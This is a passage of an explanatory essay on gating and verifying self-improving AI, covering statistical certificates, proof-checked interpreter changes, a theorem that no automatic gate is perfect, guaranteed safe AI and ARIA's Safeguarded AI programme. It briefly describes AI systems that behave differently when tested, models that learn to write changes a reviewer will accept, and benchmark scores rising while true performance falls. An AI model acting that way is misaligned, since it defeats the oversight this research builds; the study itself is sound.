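Confirming a small improvement takes a great deal of evidence. By the paper's formula, about 230,000 paired tests are enough for a candidate that is one percentage point better to have a 90 per cent chance of passing at the first attempt. A statistical method better suited to such data would need fewer, but still many thousands. By He's figures, the average change by the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its SWE-bench score by about one point, and the system measured its best agents on 200 tasks. A strict statistical gate would probably have rejected most of the changes that raised the score from 20 to 50 per cent.

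The budget can also stop further changes. If each attempt has only 50 tasks, a perfect record of 50 wins turns £1 into about £70,000. From the 47th attempt onwards the gate requires more than that, so no candidate can pass. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from a single attempt can be, then with probability 1 the system accepts only a finite number of changes. To keep improving, it has to collect more evidence per attempt over time.

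Lowering the total risk from 5 per cent to 0.01 per cent would raise the number of consecutive wins needed on the first attempt only from 16 to 44. That is far fewer than the roughly 300 billion trials estimated earlier for establishing a failure rate of one in 100 billion, because the certificate supports a much weaker claim, that the candidate is better on average. A program that wins 44 times in a row could still cause a serious accident once in 1,000 tasks. Wu and colleagues say that their result does not limit catastrophic losses and cannot repair a badly chosen objective.

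It also assumes that the test tasks keep coming from the same source. A self-modifying agent may influence what it is tested on, for example by generating its own training data or test cases. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), from a group at JP Morgan Chase, builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and addresses this problem. Its agent keeps the language model fixed and changes only the surrounding software and a small component that steers the model. Each change must pass an anytime-valid gate with a fixed error budget, and a ledger records every decision. It is still an open conjecture that the known guarantees hold when the agent produces its own data.

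The results so far are modest. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the gain may be chance. A gate can also select only from behaviours the fixed model can already produce.

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers an agent that can also enlarge the range of predictions it can make. For example, an agent might sort points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Each increase in the polynomial's degree lets it fit its past examples at least as well as before. With 20 different points, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even random ones, and then a perfect fit gives no reason to expect correct answers on new points. In the paper's model, the agent changes itself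 only when it has a formal proof that the change immediately increases utility. If utility increases with fit to the same 20 examples, every proof can be correct while the agent loses its ability to learn.

They prove that an agent keeps a learning guarantee that holds for every source of data if and only if the whole collection of predictors it could ever reach stays within a fixed limit of complexity. Their gate therefore accepts a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the agent's complexity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

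### Changes that carry their own proofs

Reflective programs, which can inspect and modify the software that runs them, have long been difficult to reason about. Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that, in one such setting, two expressions are interchangeable only if they are identical except for the names of their variables. Amin addresses this difficulty by requiring a proof with each change, and a language model may write both the change and its proof.

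Her main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rule for applying a function to its inputs can be changed. In its language, (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2" and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) has no meaning at first, because 2 is not a function. Someone proposes a new rule under which a number in the first position multiplies the numbers after it. Under this rule, (2 3 4) gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

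The gate accepts this because of a proof that the new rule is a conservative extension, meaning everything that worked before still gives the same result. The gate refuses a second proposal, which would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6, so no proof that old results stay the same can exist.

Amin has published the code. The repository *lean-emerald* contains about 3,600 lines written in Lean, a programming language whose built-in checker verifies proofs, and it replaces an earlier version of about 19,000 lines. Its main theorems say:

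- The multiplication rule preserves all results of the original rule.
- However many approved changes the system makes, the interpreter remains a conservative extension of the original.
- If a program without side effects gives a result on the original interpreter, it gives the same result on the modified one.

The repository also includes eight demonstrations of the interpreter. In one, a gate that accepts everything installs both rules, and (2 3 4) then gives 48. The proof-checking gate installs the multiplication rule and rejects the doubling rule.

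Because Lean checks each change from outside, the system doesn't meet the Löbian obstacle. A single proof by Amin, also in Lean, shows that approved changes can't add up to a violation. The gate guarantees much less than improvement, though. A change may be conservative and useless, and it may do anything at all in cases that used to produce an error, where a designer might have wanted the program to stop. The third theorem doesn't cover side effects, such as a warehouse robot's movements. Still, this is a working self-modifying program in which every accepted change has a proof, and none of the reports on the Gödel machine's implementation describes one.

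A related project, *climber*, applies the method to a proof system. A proposer suggests new axioms, and the gate admits them if they come with a certificate of soundness that an independent system has checked. The proof system becomes stronger with each step, whereas Löb's theorem led to chains of successors in which each agent was weaker than its parent. The proof system can grow this way because it doesn't certify itself. By Gödel's second theorem, the independent system can't certify a system as strong as itself, so the proof system can't become as strong as the independent one.

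### Why no automatic gate gets every change right

All the gates so far either accept some changes that aren't improvements or reject some that are. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, which comes from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, proves that no automatic gate can avoid both, even with a very simple measure of success. Give a program p the score J(p) = 1 if it stops and prints 1 when run on the input 0, and the score 0 otherwise. A program q improves on p if J(q) is greater than J(p). The theorem says that no program V always stops and accepts exactly those pairs (p, q) in which q improves on p. The proof is short:

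1. Suppose that V exists. Let p be a program that prints 0, so that J(p) = 0.
2. Write a program q that, on the input 0, runs V on the pair (p, q). If V accepts, q prints 0. If V rejects, q prints 1.
3. V always stops, so q always stops and prints something.
4. If V accepts q, then q prints 0 and J(q) = 0. V has accepted a change that is no improvement.
5. If V rejects q, then q prints 1 and J(q) = 1. V has rejected an improvement.

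Kleene's recursion theorem lets q refer to itself in step 2. For any mechanical way of turning one program's text into another program, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Here the transformation turns a text e into a program that runs V on (p, e) and does the opposite of what V decided.

The argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some program scores higher than another. Randomness doesn't help, because if a gate tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program can go through all the possible tosses, take the majority decision and so be a perfect gate. Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. Requiring the gate only to find one improvement in a list that contains one doesn't help either.

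The theorem covers only gates that are programs, so it leaves open whether a gate that consults people would do better. It is also about the worst case, and ordinary proposals don't contain a copy of the gate that judges them. Practice most resembles that case when a language model learns from a reviewer's past decisions what the reviewer will accept, because the model can then write changes to suit the reviewer.

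Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a gate can reject everything to avoid bad changes or accept everything to avoid missing good ones. A gate that checks proofs in a sound formal system is a more useful compromise. It never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many improvements, including the program q. Suppose that V searches for a proof that q improves on p and rejects q if it finds none within an hour. If V found a proof, q would print 0 and the proved statement would be false, which a sound system rules out. So V rejects q, and q prints 1. Anyone who trusts the formal system can see that q is an improvement, though V can't accept it.

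### Time limits and a falling true score

The theorem relies on programs that may run for any length of time. Suppose instead that the score counts only what a program does within T steps, and that the proposer offers a limited number of candidates, each within a time limit. A gate can then run every candidate for T steps and pick one that scores higher than the present program, if there is one. This gate always stops and is always right about the limited score. The program q no longer causes a problem, because it has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, and a 1 printed after that doesn't count.

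But the limited score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, each with a time limit, and the current program solves all of them correctly but too slowly. In each round, the proposer offers a version that solves one more task quickly and gets one more task wrong.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Wrong | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
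| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five changes because each is an improvement by its own measure. A gate that required a statistical certificate of a higher benchmark score would also accept them, given enough tests, and so would one that required a proof. The benchmark misses the loss because it lies beyond the time limit, not because any program is trying to deceive anyone. *The Self-Improvement Problem* suggests occasionally testing with a longer limit, which would reveal the slow correct answers. It is an open question how quickly the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the timing of these longer tests.

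This theorem and the Löbian obstacle both rest on self-reference, but they call for different remedies. The Löbian obstacle concerns trust in a single successor's proofs, which a stronger formal system or an outside checker can supply. Stronger axioms don't help against the program q, which defeats any gate that always stops, whatever formal system the gate uses. Time limits make a perfect gate possible again for the time-limited score, but Critch's theorem shows that the Löbian obstacle can remain even when the length of proofs is limited.

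## Guaranteed safe AI: what it kept and what it dropped

The gates in self-rewriting systems compare a new version of an agent with the old one. Guaranteed safe AI instead uses a verifier to check that the chance of harm from an AI system stays below a set limit, and the system need not modify itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin, as Schmidhuber and MIRI did, with the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. A capable system might also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. The group compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas fewer than 0.4 per cent now fail per decade, which the group attributes to better theory. The comparison is better evidence for theory than for proof, since the engineers who calculate loads also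 test their materials and inspect the finished bridge.

### World model, specification and verifier

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, based on everything the AI has observed and done so far. Dalrymple and colleagues define the three components in relation to it:

- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
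- The safety specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. This could be the highest probability, under the model, that the robot strikes a worker during a shift.
- The verifier V calculates or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a range of possible values.

The system passes if the whole range lies within limits people set beforehand. If the limit for the warehouse robot is one strike in a million shifts, a range from 0 to one in two million passes. A range from 0 to one in 100,000 fails, even if the true value is well below the limit. The verifier may keep computing to improve its estimate.

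The model returns a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so that it can represent uncertainty that nobody can put odds on. Engineers may know that a sensor fails once in 1,000 readings, but have no such figure for whether a worker at a junction will turn left, turn right or stand still. The model can list those three possibilities, and the verifier must show that the limit holds for each. The group sees this as a way to keep models of people understandable, because a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI, and probably one that nobody could inspect.

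A specification must also be one that can be satisfied completely, so that the system gains nothing by pushing further. Schmidhuber's petrol robot never reaches that point, because its reward grows with every hour it survives. But a limit on harm doesn't make a system useful, since a warehouse robot that never leaves its charging point stays within the limit.

The group also sketches a definition of "harm". Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default value representing what is normal. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when an alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose the robot parks in front of a fire exit, and the outcome for a worker has a value of 0.4 when the default is 0.9. If parking elsewhere would have led to 0.9, the robot has caused harm. The group calls this definition a starting point and says it would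 be very hard to implement in a complex world model.

### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The ranks can't be compared across components, so a level 5 verifier is not equivalent to a level 5 world model.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
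| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against scientific ones | Natural language, which an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | Test templates with randomly varied details |
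| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would eventually cover every input |
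| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The group wants a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A level 6 verifier would cover everything if it ran forever, but after a week nobody can tell how much it has missed. For formal proofs, the group thinks level 9 is enough, because people can read the proof-checking program, which may be only a few hundred lines long, instead of the proof itself.

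Level 5 in the first column has no world model, just like level 0. Without a model, a specification can refer only to a system's inputs and outputs, as in "the program always returns an even number". Such a claim can be true in every possible world, but a claim about injured workers can't, so it needs a model of the warehouse.

Engineers already write world models for autopilots by hand. For more complicated environments, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests having language models write them as probabilistic programs, or having neural networks learn a distribution over many possible theories. One system can combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser model of the people around it.

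The group also gives a formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The arithmetic is the same as in MIRI's compounding-error argument, but applied to steps in time instead of rewrites, so an ε of one in a million again guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of success over a million steps. The true probability may be much higher, because the formula treats every error in the model as a violation.

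### A self-driving car

Dalrymple and colleagues outline eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. One is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of prioritised rules, so that not hitting anyone can outrank staying in lane. The world model describes the car, the road, the weather and other people. While the car drives, monitors check that the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over with a smaller set of core rules.

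The following numbers are illustrative. The car travels at 10 metres per second and brakes as soon as a pedestrian ahead is 22 metres away. In the world model, the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. Pedestrians may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

1. The car covers 5 metres while it reacts and 10 metres while it brakes, so it stops after 15 metres and 2.5 seconds.
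2. In 2.5 seconds, a pedestrian covers at most 5 metres.
3. Together they cover at most 20 metres, which is less than 22. The car therefore stops before it reaches the pedestrian.

This argument covers every path the pedestrian might take without assigning probabilities to them. It assumes that the car sees the pedestrian. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters, and the verifier can report that as an upper bound. If fog blinds both at once, the figure could be as high as one in 1,000. The proof must therefore state the independence assumption, and somebody has to find evidence for it.

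A child who runs at 4 metres per second covers 10 metres before the car stops, which is enough for a collision. The proof is still valid, but its model doesn't cover a child running that fast. The group's definition requires a model to include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution, for example by assuming that people can sprint. A monitor that detects someone moving faster than 2 metres per second can also alert the backup system, which has to bring the car to a safe stop because switching it off would be dangerous.

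The specification applies to the car as a whole, so the verifier uses only the error rate of the component that recognises pedestrians. It doesn't need a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like, which nobody knows how to write.

### Provably compliant systems

Some of these ideas come from *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, September 2023), which argued that an AI's computations are dangerous to people only when they lead to harmful actions, so one can leave the AI opaque and demand a safety proof for each action it recommends. The paper claimed that this approach is the only way for humanity to have very good reason to expect safety, rather than merely turn out to be safe.

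Tegmark and Omohundro's design starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified software by exploiting the chips it runs on. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in neighboring cells. A proof about the software doesn't cover this, just as the proof about the even-number program didn't cover overflow. Tegmark and Omohundro want simple devices, such as sensors and memory, to come with proofs from the laws of physics that they meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. Engineers would then build larger "provably compliant systems" from these parts, and the proof for each system would rely on the proofs for its components.

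Several modest uses don't require a model of society. A computer could provably refuse a login without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser could provably be unable to make certain pathogens. AI chips could stop working outside a permitted area or after a set date. A device could erase its secret keys when someone tampers with it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that other AI systems could replace neural networks with ordinary programs that do the same job and are easier to verify. Both co-wrote the 2024 paper, which is less absolute. It presents guaranteed safe AI as part of a portfolio that includes testing, and allows that there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees.

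### Safeguarded AI in Britain

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. Dalrymple designed the programme and published the original plan in early 2024. The plan had three parts. An April 2025 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described the first as a language and platform for maintaining world models and specifications and for checking proof certificates. The second part would train AI systems to use this platform, and the third would apply the results. Nine teams began work on applications in spring 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

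Besides producing useful tools, ARIA originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that approves its outputs. It planned to do this by showing that advanced AI could be profitable under mathematical guarantees.

Much of this plan changed within two years. In an interview published in November 2025, the programme's director explained why he had stopped the second part shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). He had expected to select no team, because ordinary progress in AI seemed likely to supply many of the required abilities soon. ARIA later cancelled the next round of applications in areas such as energy and logistics, though existing projects could finish. The planners had thought that dangerous AI systems might not become openly available, but they concluded that they had been wrong.

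Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. By then ARIA had decided to move £18 million from machine learning to the tools for modelling and proof. The plan's first application is cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS as a precedent, an American defence research programme that tested formally verified software on real systems. Verified components, such as the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. Such proofs used to take too much work for large systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

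As of late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the funding call, lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a verified component, with the next deadline on 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

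The revised plan keeps the mathematics, but the gatekeeper is no longer its main route to safety. Verified software makes a hospital or a power grid harder to attack, including for an AI, but it doesn't limit what the AI may try. The 2024 framework was meant to limit the AI itself, and the project on containing agents comes closest to that aim.

### What an AI can find and a small program can check

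In Ammann's plan, AI searches for certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, while "the checker stays small and trusted". Her examples include supermartingales, quantities that never rise on average. The martingale that Steinhardt proposed for self-modifying AI in 2013 is the special case in which the average stays the same.

Suppose that the warehouse robot is ten steps away from a worker. In the world model, its distance shrinks by one step each second with probability 1/3 and grows by one step with probability 2/3, because the controller steers away. Nobody can simulate the robot's movements for ever, but a certificate makes this unnecessary. Give each distance k the value 2^(−k), which is 1 at a distance of zero, where the robot hits the worker. The average value one second later is

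1/3 × 2^(−(k−1)) + 2/3 × 2^(−(k+1)) = 2^(−k)

The value therefore stays the same on average, like the money of a gambler who makes fair bets. It starts at 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, so the chance that it ever reaches 1, however long the system runs, is at most 1 in 1,024.

A real robot has far more possible states, and no one could guess a suitable formula. An AI can train a neural network to produce the values, and the checker only has to confirm that, from every state, the average next value is no higher than the current one. If the network is bad, the check fails. The check can still be a large calculation, but it doesn't depend on how the AI found the certificate or on the AI's goals.

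### Item by item

Guaranteed safe AI can be set beside the two older programmes part by part:

| | Gödel machine | Tiling agents | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Axioms about a set M of possible environments | Axioms from which the agent proves what an action leads to | A world model that returns a set of probability distributions |
| Standard | A utility function to maximise | A goal that successors must keep | A specification that the system can satisfy completely |
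| Statement to prove | Switching now is worth more than waiting | The action leads to the goal | The chance of harm stays below a limit |
| Who finds the proof | The machine's own searcher | The agent | Any AI, which nobody need trust |
| Who checks it | Instructions inside the machine, which a rewrite may replace | The agent | A program outside the AI |
| If there is no proof | The machine carries on as it is | The agent takes no such action | The verifier blocks the output, or a backup takes over |
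| Later versions | The first proof must account for them | They must meet the same standard | They need a new check |

The world model is close to Schmidhuber's axioms about the environment. Both allow a set of probability distributions, and a proof must hold for every distribution in the set. In both cases, the designer has to choose between a small set that makes proofs easy and a large one that is more likely to contain the real world.

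The division between an untrusted prover and a trusted checker also predates guaranteed safe AI. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine let arbitrary programs search for proofs, but only a few fixed instructions could add a line to a proof. Fallenstein and Soares gave their agent an untrusted suggester and a checker. Guaranteed safe AI moves the checker out of the AI's reach, whereas a Gödel machine may overwrite its own.

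An outside verifier also greatly reduces how much has to be formally described. A Gödel machine needs axioms that list its entire initial software, and a tiling agent has to reason about its successor's code. A verifier that checks each output separately needs no description of how the AI produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model of the world may be simpler than a policy that does well in it, as the rules of chess are simpler than a strong chess program. The advantage is smaller when the verifier has to approve a policy in advance, because the proof must then cover what the policy does in every situation.

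Because the guarantee limits harm instead of requiring an action to be better than all alternatives, the verifier also doesn't need an upper limit on how much could be gained by waiting. Fallenstein and Soares argued that a Gödel machine could not establish such a limit. But the guarantee no longer means that the action is a good one. Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, but these compare the action with only one alternative.

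In the older programmes, the proof is also meant to persuade a different audience, the agent that holds it. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to persuade regulators and competitors who don't trust the AI's developer, and they compare it to the inspections that made nuclear treaties possible. Each party can run the checker itself. Ammann adds that the parties also need reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

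Guaranteed safe AI mostly drops the approval of successors. The nearest equivalent in the 2024 paper is a time limit, after which an AI system shuts down or changes to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This leaves aside whether an AI will keep its original goal, a question that was central to MIRI. In a passage that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reproduces, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a general AI would never stray far from its initial goal, unless the AI needed impossible amounts of computation. Guaranteed safe AI can work even if Goertzel is right, because a verifier can check outputs without reference to the AI's goal.

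### Does an outside checker avoid Löb's theorem?

Suppose an AI recommends an action together with a proof, in a formal system T, that the chance of a strike stays below the limit. The checker confirms the proof and releases the action. T never has to prove that its own theorems are true, because the people who installed the checker already trust T. The same holds for the permanent core that some researchers suggested for self-modifying agents.

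An insurer might want a guarantee about the whole arrangement, such as a proof that the checker will never release an action that exceeds the limit. The natural proof uses the soundness schema for T, which T can't prove.

A stronger system can prove the guarantee. If each claim covers a fixed number of steps in a model that a computer can calculate exactly, adding the axiom that T is consistent is enough, as in the chain of weaker systems. The insurer has to accept this axiom only once, whereas each agent in the chain used up such an axiom to approve the next.

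The obstacle can return when an AI improves the verifier, for example by offering a faster checker for proofs in T. If the old checker treats the replacement like any other action, it requires a proof that the replacement keeps the chance of harm below the limit. Whether it does depends on everything the new checker will ever approve, so the natural proof again needs the soundness schema. The verifier's builders can avoid this with a separate rule for changes to the verifier, which requires a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one would accept. That is an ordinary theorem about two programs, and T may well prove it without any claim about its own reliability.

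If the AI proposes stronger axioms, the new system and T can't agree on what is provable, because the new axioms are meant to prove things that T can't. T also can't prove that the enlarged system is consistent, since it would then have proved its own consistency too. People could accept the new axioms on other grounds, as mathematicians do, or rely on a still stronger system. Either way, the judgement comes from outside T, and an AI that handled its own upgrades would have no one outside to provide it.

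A similar problem arises if the AI builds a second AI that carries its own copy of the checker and works alone. The Löbian obstacle then returns, as it did for a robot with a permanent core building another robot. It does not return if the second AI must send its actions to the same checker as the first.

Improvements to the checker are a realistic prospect. Ammann considers today's proof software unsuited to fleets of AI agents, and wants checking to be fast, parallel and close to the language model that writes the proofs. She assumes that such agents can help without being trusted blindly, though she lists how much depends on their reliability and alignment as an open question. If agents also help to write the new checker, the rule for accepting their work becomes the most important part of the design.

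Certificates can partly handle successive changes. Suppose each new controller for the robot comes with its own certificate, whose value at the changeover is no higher than the old certificate's. The value of the certificate in use still never rises on average, so the 1 in 1,024 limit on risk covers the whole sequence of controllers, however long it is. MIRI wanted this kind of bound for a sequence of successors, but here an outside checker has to approve each certificate, and the world model has to stay correct throughout.

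### Descent and resemblance

Despite these similarities, the published record provides little evidence that guaranteed safe AI grew out of the older programmes. The 2024 paper's long reference list includes nothing by Schmidhuber and nothing on tiling agents or Löb's theorem. Ammann's plan recommends 17 works, including the 2024 paper and the reports on seL4 and HACMS, but none on the Gödel machine or from MIRI.

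Dalrymple and colleagues do cite people connected with MIRI, though on other subjects. They name Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* among the early warnings about advanced AI, and they cite a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky on "corrigibility", the property of accepting correction from people. In one figure they place "Agent Foundations", the name of MIRI's research agenda, on the scale of world models, without a reference. Joar Skalse, one of the two lead authors of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, had earlier written a paper on learned optimisation with several others, including Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*. That paper was about AI systems that acquire goals of their own in training, not proofs about successors.

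In the group's account of the framework's origins, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple discovered at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park how similar their plans were. Dalrymple credits Eric Drexler's "open agency model", in which separate parts of a system set goals, solve problems and check solutions. The group doesn't claim that having three components is new, and traces the arrangement back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. It says it also draws on fields such as the formal verification of software, safety engineering and research on confining a powerful AI.

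The missing references don't rule out an influence, since authors can know work they don't cite. But independent development is a simpler explanation for the shared features. Software verification had long separated finding a proof from checking it, and any proof about a physical system needs a description of its surroundings, so researchers who wanted proofs about AI could have arrived at the same features.

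## What a proof leaves unproved: specification, model of the world and cost

Any proof about a physical system starts from a written description of that system and its surroundings. The main objection to relying on proof for safety is that this description remains unproved. Another objection was that proofs took too much work, but AI has weakened it.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. A proof shows that a statement follows from the axioms of a formal system. The program, the specification and the world model in a safety proof are all formal objects.
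2. Safety concerns the world. A machine is safe if it does not in fact hurt people.
3. To get from the theorem to the world, someone has to assume that the specification rules out the harms people care about, and that the model allows for everything that may happen.
4. The proof takes these assumptions for granted and does not establish them.
5. The proof therefore supports a claim of safety only as far as people have other grounds for the assumptions.

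The specification gap is the difference between what a specification rules out and what its writers wanted it to rule out. The world-model gap is the difference between the world model and the actual world.

The fourth premise is the one most open to dispute, because engineers can sometimes prove part of the link, for example that a model of a warehouse correctly simplifies the laws of physics. That proof also assumes the laws themselves and the warehouse's initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone. Those facts come from observation. A further proof can rest on better-supported assumptions, but it cannot remove them all.

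Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure of the specification, 95 per cent sure of the model and 99.9 per cent sure of the proof. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10 + 5 + 0.1 = 15.1 per cent, so they can be about 85 per cent confident that the machine is safe. A perfect proof would raise that figure by 0.1 percentage points, while halving the doubt about the specification would raise it by 5.

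### A pump that obeys its specification

Suppose a hospital pump gives a painkiller when the patient presses a button, and more than 10 mg of the drug in the body can stop the patient's breathing (the figures here are illustrative). The specification limits the pump to 6 mg in any clock hour, and engineers have proved that the software always respects this limit.

1. At 1.59 the patient presses the button and receives 6 mg. The total for the hour that began at 1.00 is 6 mg, which the specification allows.
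2. At 2.00 a new hour begins. The patient presses again and receives another 6 mg.
3. The patient has now had 12 mg in one minute, and stops breathing.

The proof is correct, but the writers meant any period of sixty minutes. Suppose they correct this, and the engineers prove that a new version, which gives 1 mg every hour, meets the limit. The drug can still build up. If the body removes half of it every four hours, the amount just after each dose approaches 1/(1 − 2^(−1/4)), or about 6.3 mg. A better specification would require that the patient's body never contain more than 10 mg.

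That specification is closer to what the hospital wants, but it replaces a specification gap with a world-model gap, because the verifier now needs a model of the body. If the model assumes a half-life of four hours, the verifier can prove that the pump is safe. In a patient with failing kidneys, the half-life might be twelve hours, and the same doses would then build up towards 17.8 mg and pass 10 mg at the fifteenth dose.

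Cryptographers have run into this problem in practice. MIRI cites Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on an early version of RSA encryption, which exploited the error messages returned after failed attempts. Attackers have also exploited a computer's power consumption and radiation, which security proofs usually leave out. MIRI expected a specification of "friendliness" to be much harder to write than one for security, because it involves a good deal of philosophy.

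### The Gödel machine's axioms and Hibbard's objection

A Gödel machine describes the world through its environment axioms, which limit the environment to a set of probability distributions. Suppose a warehouse robot's axioms imply that its camera will always show aisle 4 clear, but one morning the camera shows a pallet there. The instruction state2theorem then adds the camera reading as a theorem that contradicts the axioms. The proof searcher can derive any target theorem from this contradiction, including one for a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem no longer applies, because it assumes consistent axioms.

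An axiom that assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to a clear aisle avoids the contradiction. But if the axioms also treat each morning as independent of the others, the robot will keep predicting a clear aisle with 99.9 per cent probability, however many pallets it finds there.

At the other extreme, M may contain every distribution a computer could calculate. One of them makes the aisle clear on every day so far and blocked from tomorrow on. Since a theorem has to hold for every distribution in M, the robot can't use a thousand clear mornings to prove anything about the next one. To learn from experience, it has to treat some distributions as more likely than others before it has seen any evidence.

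In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard argues that these prior probabilities are arbitrary, and that an agent's proofs about its environment are therefore "no more reliable than statistical calculations". Even an agent that only counts how often an action preceded an event has to assume that its memory is reliable. He exempts proofs in pure mathematics, which need no observations. He also thinks that logical certainty makes an agent too inefficient to behave intelligently, and notes that AI's recent successes came after researchers turned from logic to statistical learning.

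Hibbard is right that a proof and a statistical calculation from the same wrong prior will both mislead, but they differ when the model is right. Engineers could simulate a thousand random patients on the pump and find that none exceeds 10 mg. As with the thousand test inputs for the even-number program, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 300 in 100,000 patients. A proof covers every patient the model allows, and it can cover a whole range of half-lives without anyone deciding how likely each one is.

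Hibbard would instead estimate the probability that an agent departs from its designers' intentions, and minimize that probability. In his design, an AI first learns a model of the world while other, safer systems act. Before letting it act, people study simulations of the futures it would try to bring about, and they wait until the estimated errors in its model and its values are small enough. His estimates also depend on prior probabilities, and he expects a proposal as complex as his own to contain errors.

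### Dickson's five limits

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues from an engineer's perspective against the claims of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple's group. He predicts five limits on what formal verification will do for AI safety in the near term.

His first point is that proofs will cover symbols and rough approximations of the world, but not the physical behaviour of AI systems. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs. This did not guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that its computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software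 would reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

The second limit is complexity. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Third, a simulation needs data about its starting point. Google's scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain in a project that took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would produce about a million times as much.

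Fourth, Dickson doubts that AI will help in time. He accepts that it will improve theorem proving, but sees little evidence that it can supply the models and measurements. Experts have already spent millions of hours on these, so he doesn't expect human-expert-level AI to transform the work. He thinks superintelligent AI might, but that by then it would be too late.

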